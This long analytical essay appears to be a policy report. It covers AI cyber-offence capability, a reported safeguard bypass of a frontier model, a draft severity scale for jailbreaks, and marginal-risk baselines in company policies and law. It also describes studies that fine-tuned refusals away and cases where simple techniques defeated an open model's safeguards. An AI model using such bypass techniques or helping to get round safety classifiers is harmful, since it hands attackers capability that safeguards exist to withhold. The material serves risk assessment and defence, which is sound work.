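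SC Media reports that the letter made two arguments. The first was that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could do what the bypass had allowed. This agrees with Anthropic's later tests but adds little independent support, since Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. The second, more general argument was that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The ExploitBench results are evidence against this, at least for hard browser flaws. Anthropic, on whose behalf the signatories were arguing, also disagreed, saying in its 30 June post that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

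Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and judged the answers while its new product was off the market. That doesn't make the results wrong. Amazon or the government could easily refute Anthropic's claim that even Haiku 4.5 produced the demonstration if it were false. Amazon, which had the original evidence, did not publicly dispute the tests when Fable returned. Amy Herzog, Amazon's cloud security chief, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the latest safeguards kept adversaries from gaining significant new security capabilities. She did not say whether the earlier safeguards had also done this. Amazon had a commercial reason to welcome Fable back, although it had acted against that interest by raising the alarm.

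The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls, could have settled more of this dispute. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old safeguards, which had caused the alarm, and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement concerns how hard Fable is to misuse and doesn't address whether weaker models could match what got past the safeguards. The account of CAISI's view also comes from Anthropic. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists the centre's evaluations of several Chinese models, but its summaries do not mention Fable 5. One refers to a joint test with AISI without naming the model.

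Some of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless in its response, and a source familiar with the calls said it had dismissed the initial concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Evidence about weaker models can't resolve this disagreement, because a company may be right that a bypass is harmless and still have been too slow to investigate it.

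### The new safeguard

While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This fits Moussouris's warning that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence.

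When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so unless Opus refuses, the user may get much the same help. If Anthropic's argument is right, the new classifier prevented little or no misuse of the kind in Amazon's report, while blocking requests from programmers. The classifier could still have been worthwhile if the technique also worked on harder tasks, where Fable would have been more useful than Opus.

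Anthropic's safeguards already reflected this argument. Its published rules for Fable are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and they treat flaws that others can find as low-risk. The classifiers still block many low-risk requests because Anthropic left a wide margin for error. The company says Amazon's technique bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

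### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but there was no agreed way to rate a bypass of an AI model's safeguards. After Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four axes:

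| Axis | What it measures | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Experts work much faster, or the model produces expert-level work, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets or tasks |
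| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to produce a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the bypass soon.

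If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Otherwise, a published trick that makes a model recite facts from any security textbook at the first attempt could score highly on breadth, ease and discoverability. Those points might add up to a serious rating, even though the information is available in any library.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases set that month, somebody bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can do. Anthropic treats both as severe. In a third case, somebody does the same with a present-day model. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and Anthropic rates the bypass CJS-0.

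That verdict on the output is sensible, because an attacker who wants to find Log4Shell today can use a scanner. But the output is also evidence of what the model can do, and that evidence may matter more than the output itself. A model that could work out Log4Shell without having read about it might be able to find the next flaw of that kind. A rating of zero is safe only if someone has checked that the bypass doesn't unlock that ability too.

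### What a stop at zero can miss

Capability gain depends on what testers have tried. Suppose a researcher uses a new technique to make a model find three flaws that a free scanner also finds. The gain is zero, so scoring stops before a reviewer considers breadth, meaning what else the technique works on. A month later, someone uses the same technique to get an attack on a fully protected browser, and the rating jumps, though the technique was just as dangerous in the first month. Reviewers could have raised the level at their discretion, but only if they had suspected that the technique could do more.

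If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would score zero or close to it. A score that low would have given the government little reason to act, but it would have reflected only the evidence in the report. The disagreement over what else the bypass could do would have remained. Under a better rule, testers would stop scoring only after trying the technique on tasks that weaker models cannot do.

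The scale may also undervalue help for novices. The capability axis measures whether a bypass is useful to experts "and not only novices". Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, so it does not measure how much a bypass helps someone who knows little about hacking. In the earlier example with made-up figures, novices accounted for nearly all the extra crimes. A bypass that mainly helped novices might get a low score for capability gain, and none of the other axes would make up for it.

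The draft accounts for false alarms. If a bypassed model produces many results and only an expert can tell which ones work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply that judgement. Reviewers need to apply the same standard to the weaker model in the comparison.

### Criticism and rival proposals

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable: how many kinds of request a bypass works on, whether it lasts through long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the result is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The danger score is lower if the resulting abilities are already available elsewhere, but CNAS does not propose ending the assessment there. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. In the Fable case, that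 would have provided independent testing and evidence about what else the bypass could do.

In July the security newsletter Resilient Cyber published *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which draws on two decades of experience with CVSS. It says Anthropic's four axes are a solid foundation but leave out where the model is running. A bypass of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same bypass of an AI agent controlling a company's live systems. The article also questions whether people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and favors placing it with an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws.

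Adam Gleave has seen how companies handle such reports because he leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Taking a finding no further once it scores zero could make this worse if the company both assigns the score and chooses the weaker models for comparison.

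FAR.AI also tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This independently supports Anthropic's claim that Fable is hard to misuse. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July, after the new classifier was in place, so they are weaker evidence about the version Amazon tested in June.

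In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades a bypass by the capability gained, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, and Resilient Cyber's objection to companies rating their own models also applies to this proposal.

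## The choice of baseline

Anthropic's severity scale rates the present-day Log4Shell bypass at zero only because its baseline includes the tools attackers already have, including weaker AI models. A reviewer who left those models out might score some bypasses much higher. Anyone who argues that a weaker model would suffice also chooses a baseline, often without saying so, because saying that a model adds nothing means comparing it with a particular state of the world.

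### Two readings of one finding

Suppose a test finds that a new frontier model helps fraudsters barely more than a free model from last year. The developer concludes that the new model is safe to release, while a fraud investigator concludes from the same result that nobody should have released the free one.

Here are made-up yearly losses from fraud in two countries:

| Models available | Losses in country A | Losses in country B |
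|---|---|---|
| None | $99 million | $40 million |
| Free model | $100 million | $100 million |
| Free model and frontier model | $101 million | $101 million |

The frontier model adds $1 million in both countries, so a test comparing it with the free model would give the same result in both. But the free model added $1 million in country A and $60 million in country B, so the investigator has a much better case in country B. To find out which country they live in, the two would have to measure what fraudsters achieve with neither model. Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos Preview allowed that kind of measurement because one group had only the internet. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc had no comparable group in their tests of Mythos's software findings, so their results can't be used to estimate how much harm weaker models had already made possible.

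Even a third measurement might not settle the argument. Whether $60 million is too much depends on what the free model is worth to everyone else and on whether the country could prevent the fraud in some other way. If the free model is open-weight, nobody can recall it, but the investigator can still ask for better defences and more caution about the next release.

The argument that a weaker model would suffice is about the marginal risk, the last $1 million. The absolute risk is still $101 million in both countries. Marginal and absolute risk can be much further apart than this. A discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* considers three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 99.2%, and stopping any one developer would lower it only to 96%. Each could truthfully say that it added about three percentage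 points.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named the two main choices. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In country B, the frontier model looks $61 million worse than the pre-AI baseline and $1 million worse than the post-AI one. The name "pre-AI" is a little loose, since people could already use GPT-4 in 2023.

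Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' published safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how varied the policies were in the middle of that year:

| Company | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, when first assessing a model's risk before safeguards |
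| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Everything people can already achieve, including with other frontier models |
| Amazon | Other public research and "existing tools" |

Williams and colleagues point out that Amazon's wording might or might not include other companies' models. In country B, a company using Anthropic's baseline could report an increase about sixty times as large as a company using Microsoft's, even if both assessed the same model and agreed on the facts.

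Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation would take very little effort and would prevent much confusion. The third is much harder to follow, because aggregate risk comes from every developer's models and no company controls the total.

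A pre-AI baseline has a practical advantage because records exist from before modern AI. When Murray and colleagues model a risk, they first estimate what it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and then estimate what the models add. These records get older every year, though, and the Frontier Model Forum objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst who simply compared this year's fraud losses with those of 2023 would wrongly attribute to AI any increase caused by more people banking online.

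### Risk creep

The Forum's main worry about comparing each model with those already available is "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one even though no single increase crosses a limit. Suppose fraud costs a country $100 million a year and each new model raises annual losses by 10% over the previous level. After ten releases, annual losses would be $259 million, about 2.6 times (1.1^10) the original amount, yet ten developers could each correctly report a modest increase.

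The first release adds $10 million to losses and the tenth adds almost $24 million, though both are 10% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because equal percentages can differ in this way. For example, it says 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If the country allowed no release to add more than $15 million, it would stop the sixth. But ten releases that each added $10 million would all pass, and losses would still double. A limit measured from a fixed starting point works better here. If the country refused to let losses rise more than 50% above their original level, it would stop the fifth of the releases that each add 10%.

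It would also have to detect increases this small, which is difficult. Active Site's laboratory trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of that size would usually miss an increase of 10%, so ten such increases in a row could more than double the risk without any of the ten trials finding a significant difference.

The calculation counts against only some versions of the argument from a weaker model. If a new model adds nothing, ten releases like it also add nothing. If each adds 1%, the total after ten is about 10%, which better defences might well cancel out. Risk creep is a problem for the claim that a model adds only a little. Most evidence that a weaker model would suffice supports a claim of this kind, because tests can seldom rule out a small difference.

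*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with other models, instead of with the web, can be useful in judging a particular release, but it describes making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline and criteria set in advance to judge the risk that remains after precautions. AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

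### The case for a post-AI baseline

If the free model in country B is open-weight, the developer of the frontier model cannot prevent the $60 million of harm. Withholding the frontier model would prevent at most $1 million of fraud, and customers would lose the model's value to them. A pre-AI baseline would attribute $61 million to the new model, but nearly all of that harm would happen anyway, so the post-AI figure is the right one for this decision.

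Much of the literature accepts this reasoning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that marginal risk will usually be the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also says that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm the model could cause later. People can retrain an open model or give it new tools years after the comparison.

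The baseline may be the developer's own earlier model, as when OpenAI compared the full GPT-2 with its August version. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a company should count its own models in the baseline or only its competitors'. If a company may count its own, it can split one large increase in risk into several small ones.

A release also changes the baseline for the next developer. If a company releases a model that adds $10 million of harm, and others then cite it to justify releasing similar models, the first release has done more than $10 million of harm. A developer who thinks others will follow should include that effect, which a comparison with today's models alone leaves out.

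European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as an example of marginal risk in another industry. The principle resembles a post-AI baseline, but regulators have normally already accepted the railways that a new railway must match, while a new AI model may only have to match one that nobody has approved.

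An analyst can also report both figures. In country B, a developer could say that its model adds $1 million to the harm possible with existing models, and that the possible harm is now $61 million higher than it would be without any models. The first figure is relevant to whether to release the model, and the second to whether the country needs to act against fraud.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

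The most thorough published use of a post-AI baseline is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what someone could do after removing the refusals. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

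They trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, where scores were available, with human experts.

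| Compared with | Retrained gpt-oss in biology | Retrained gpt-oss in cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Never better |
| Open-weight models | Generally the best, usually by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in procedures | No measured scores |

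On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. On OpenAI's own troubleshooting test, it beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the cyber model would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

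OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about these results. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field, which in biology means giving novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short in both fields. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored the same as gpt-oss-120b or close to it. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their results contributed to the decision to release.

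The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they compared the most dangerous version of their own model with ordinary versions of the others. That makes the conclusion about biology more convincing, even though OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. The conclusion about cyberattacks has less evidence behind it, because o3 was the only comparison.

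That comparison also depends on how well safeguards work. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests to represent an attacker who had fully bypassed its safeguards. If most attackers could not bypass them, an open model slightly worse than o3 might still give them help they could not otherwise get. OpenAI could also withdraw o3, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss after releasing the weights.

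With a pre-AI baseline, OpenAI would have had to ask how much better people do with gpt-oss than with the tools of 2023. Its study had no group using those older tools, but gpt-oss would probably have looked like a large advance in written answers, since the retrained model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and o3 had already beaten most virologists on one of them. The advance might have looked small in laboratory work, where Active Site found little clear benefit to novices from the frontier models of the same summer.

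The choice of baseline did not affect the decision to release gpt-oss, because the model passed both of OpenAI's tests. It would have mattered if gpt-oss had reached the High level and a rival open model had already done so. The model would then have failed the fixed test, even though its release would have added little relative to a post-AI baseline. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They warned developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases, each a small step, could push open models to a High or Critical level.

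### Baselines in law

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their models. It defines these as risks that a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

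California's law uses a pre-AI baseline for information. It excludes information that people can find publicly, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are trained on broad data for general use, so the term covers ordinary chatbots, whether frontier or not. A developer may therefore discount information its model provides because it is also in a textbook, but not because a weaker chatbot also provides it.

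This is the only exclusion that concerns what is available elsewhere, and it covers only information. The other two cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The law's definitions do not include "materially contribute". A developer might argue that its model did not materially contribute if an attacker would have done just as well with a weaker one. An opponent could reply that a model that carried out the attack contributed to it, regardless of what another model might have done.

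The spread of AI-written text could also make the exclusion harder to apply. If someone posts a chatbot's article on a public website, the wording does not make clear whether the website counts as a source other than a foundation model. If it does count, the baseline could rise with each generation of models.

SB 53 mainly covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a weaker model that can do the same harm may fall outside it. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. This is close to the fraud investigator's reading of sufficiency.

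The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, uses different baselines for different purposes. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must determine that each serious risk from the model, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It judges this mainly against capability tiers that it sets in advance, and it must leave a safety margin. It may gather information about other models on the market, but the basic test is whether the risk is acceptable, not whether it has increased.

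Under the code, a systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the chairs who led the drafting describe as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore argue that an ability stops qualifying once many weaker models have it. But the code also requires every signatory to assess four listed risks, including biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, whatever weaker models can do.

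The code uses a post-AI baseline for theft. It exempts a developer from its requirements for protecting a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is a sensible use of the argument, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one he can download. The exemption makes less sense when a model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. The code compares "capabilities" and doesn't specify how to treat that case. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether a developer may use a similar comparison to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

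The code also reduces some duties, such as outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, which would often rule out a competitor's closed model. The reference model must also have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

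Under this part of the code, a developer can't use a weaker model as its reference if that model is itself too dangerous. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had avoided.

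## What a lead of a few months is worth

A comparison with today's weaker models goes out of date as those models improve. Some people therefore argue that an open-weight model will soon do whatever the frontier model can, so holding the frontier model back is pointless. Tom Uren made this argument in Risky Business in June 2026, calling attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thought governments should instead prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

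If an open-weight model will be good enough in six months, it is not good enough now, and Uren conceded that attackers could not yet simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign. The frontier model therefore adds risk in the meantime, and the dispute is about whether six months is long enough to matter. Holding the frontier model back would not stop attackers from eventually getting the capability, but it is one way to gain time for the preparations Uren recommends.

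### How far behind open-weight models are

Two recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones appear to differ widely. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability was about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap in general ability at about three months.

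Two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, measured the gap in July using GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains AISI's measurement. Epoch AI had published an average gap for general ability in May.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best models since January | 4 months |
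| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Some of the difference comes from when the gap is measured. Raschka looks for the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. That day was 64 days before the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days in the past, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3's gap about seven weeks after its weights came out, and the gap would have been nearer five months at release. Epoch AI also made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available.

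CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was less far behind in cyberattacks than in other work. The gap may depend more on the kind of cyber task. AISI's larger gap was on long network attacks, where small weaknesses add up over many steps, though AISI regards that comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

The estimated lead also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests may overstate the ability of models that are trying to catch up. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A company deciding whether to withhold a model should count its lead from the day it could have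 released the model.

A developer of an open-weight model could try to keep it further behind in cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training. The history of Mythos Preview suggests this may have only a limited effect. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to attack software, and its ability came from general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. A developer that wants those skills will probably get much of the hacking ability with them.

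### What defenders did with the lead

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues compared the model with fuzzers, programs that feed random data to other software to make it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they also became one of the defenders' most important tools. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders eventually too, but thought attackers might gain first if companies released the models carelessly. Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to let the makers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

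In its May update, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners in the programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

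Less evidence exists on how many of these flaws were fixed. By May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "weird" that so few had been patched and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since September.

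Dividing 217 by 37,966 is unfair to Anthropic, because most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked or sent to a maintainer. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the dashboard covers only open-source projects, so it does not show when Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave more useful figures at the end of November. It reported that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about one in eight. Better counting may partly explain the rise from 217 in less than a month, since Anthropic had said in May that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

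The head start seems to have helped most where organisations could repair their own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Companies using Anthropic's scanning service fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, according to Anthropic, because they did not have to wait for volunteers. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos, so defenders could have made some of this progress without special access. AISLE's results also suggest this.

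### How much remains unfixed

Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos could find and exploit, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After three months 500 are left, and after six months 250. In general:

share left = (1/2)^(length of lead ÷ time taken to fix half)

| Time taken to fix half | Left after a three-month lead | Left after a six-month lead |
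|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

Whether fixing three quarters of the 1,000 flaws in six months is enough depends partly on how many of them a company's software had. If it had one, there is a 75% chance that someone has fixed it by then. If it had eight, each with the same independent chance of a fix, the chance that all eight are gone is only 10%. An attacker who needs just one flaw could still attack most companies that started with eight.

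Real repairs may also be slower than a steady halving. Defenders will probably fix the easy flaws first, and programmers keep adding new ones. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, but somebody has to verify and report it first. In May, Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Users also have to install each patch, and some never will.

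*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) has since shortened the time Anthropic gives maintainers before it makes a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon anyway, but it will help users only if maintainers can fix flaws that quickly.

Biology may have no equivalent of a software patch. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, whereas protecting people from a new disease requires developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, then giving it to each person separately. It may also be unclear which disease to prepare for. Governments can use a delay to improve disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but six months is not long for any of these.

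The lead in biology does not appear much longer than in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones it was given.

A delay could be valuable even if nobody used it to prepare. In Righetti's model, an AI system that could coach people through a biological attack added about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so keeping it out of reach for six months would avoid about 6,000. That estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that no other AI system offers similar help in the meantime. But it shows why expecting people to have a capability by next summer anyway is not a sufficient reason to release it today.

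### When an open-weight model caught up

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so its lead over GLM-5.3 was a little under five months. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, about a third would have remained at the end of that lead.

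*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's index also put the two models close together, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

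In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought so because GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected that a leak of Mythos would have clearly increased the number of security incidents, but as an acceleration, not a sudden jump in risk.

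One weakness of his comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had used Mythos for almost five months, whereas an open-weight Mythos in April would have arrived before they had repaired any software. The quiet September could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start worked. The repair figures give Lambert some support, because maintainers had fixed only about 200 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by early September. Patches to open-source software can therefore explain little of the calm. Repairs to large commercial products might explain more of it, but outsiders cannot count most of them.

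The calm ended in October, when software makers disclosed a rapid series of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and several in GitLab, a service that many companies use to store their code. People began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

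On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous and not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. He still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

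The October disclosures are weaker evidence against Lambert than they may seem. A disclosure means somebody has found a flaw, and often that a fix is ready, so a rise in disclosures may mean defenders are working faster. Lambert does not trace any of the flaws to GLM-5.3, and he notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. But in November the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks, some using cheap open models, which fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than it fits a prediction of disaster or of no change.

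### The patch gap

A fix can help attackers, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. The time between the two is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They gave the model up to 48 hours with each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, and it built a working attack for every version. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies that supplied the model blocked the work.

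Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. But they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preparing a realistic test environment, and such a hacker would have neither the money nor their expertise. The $1,000 figure better indicates what a criminal group would pay after someone had done that preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though the team thought that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible example because early benchmark data suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

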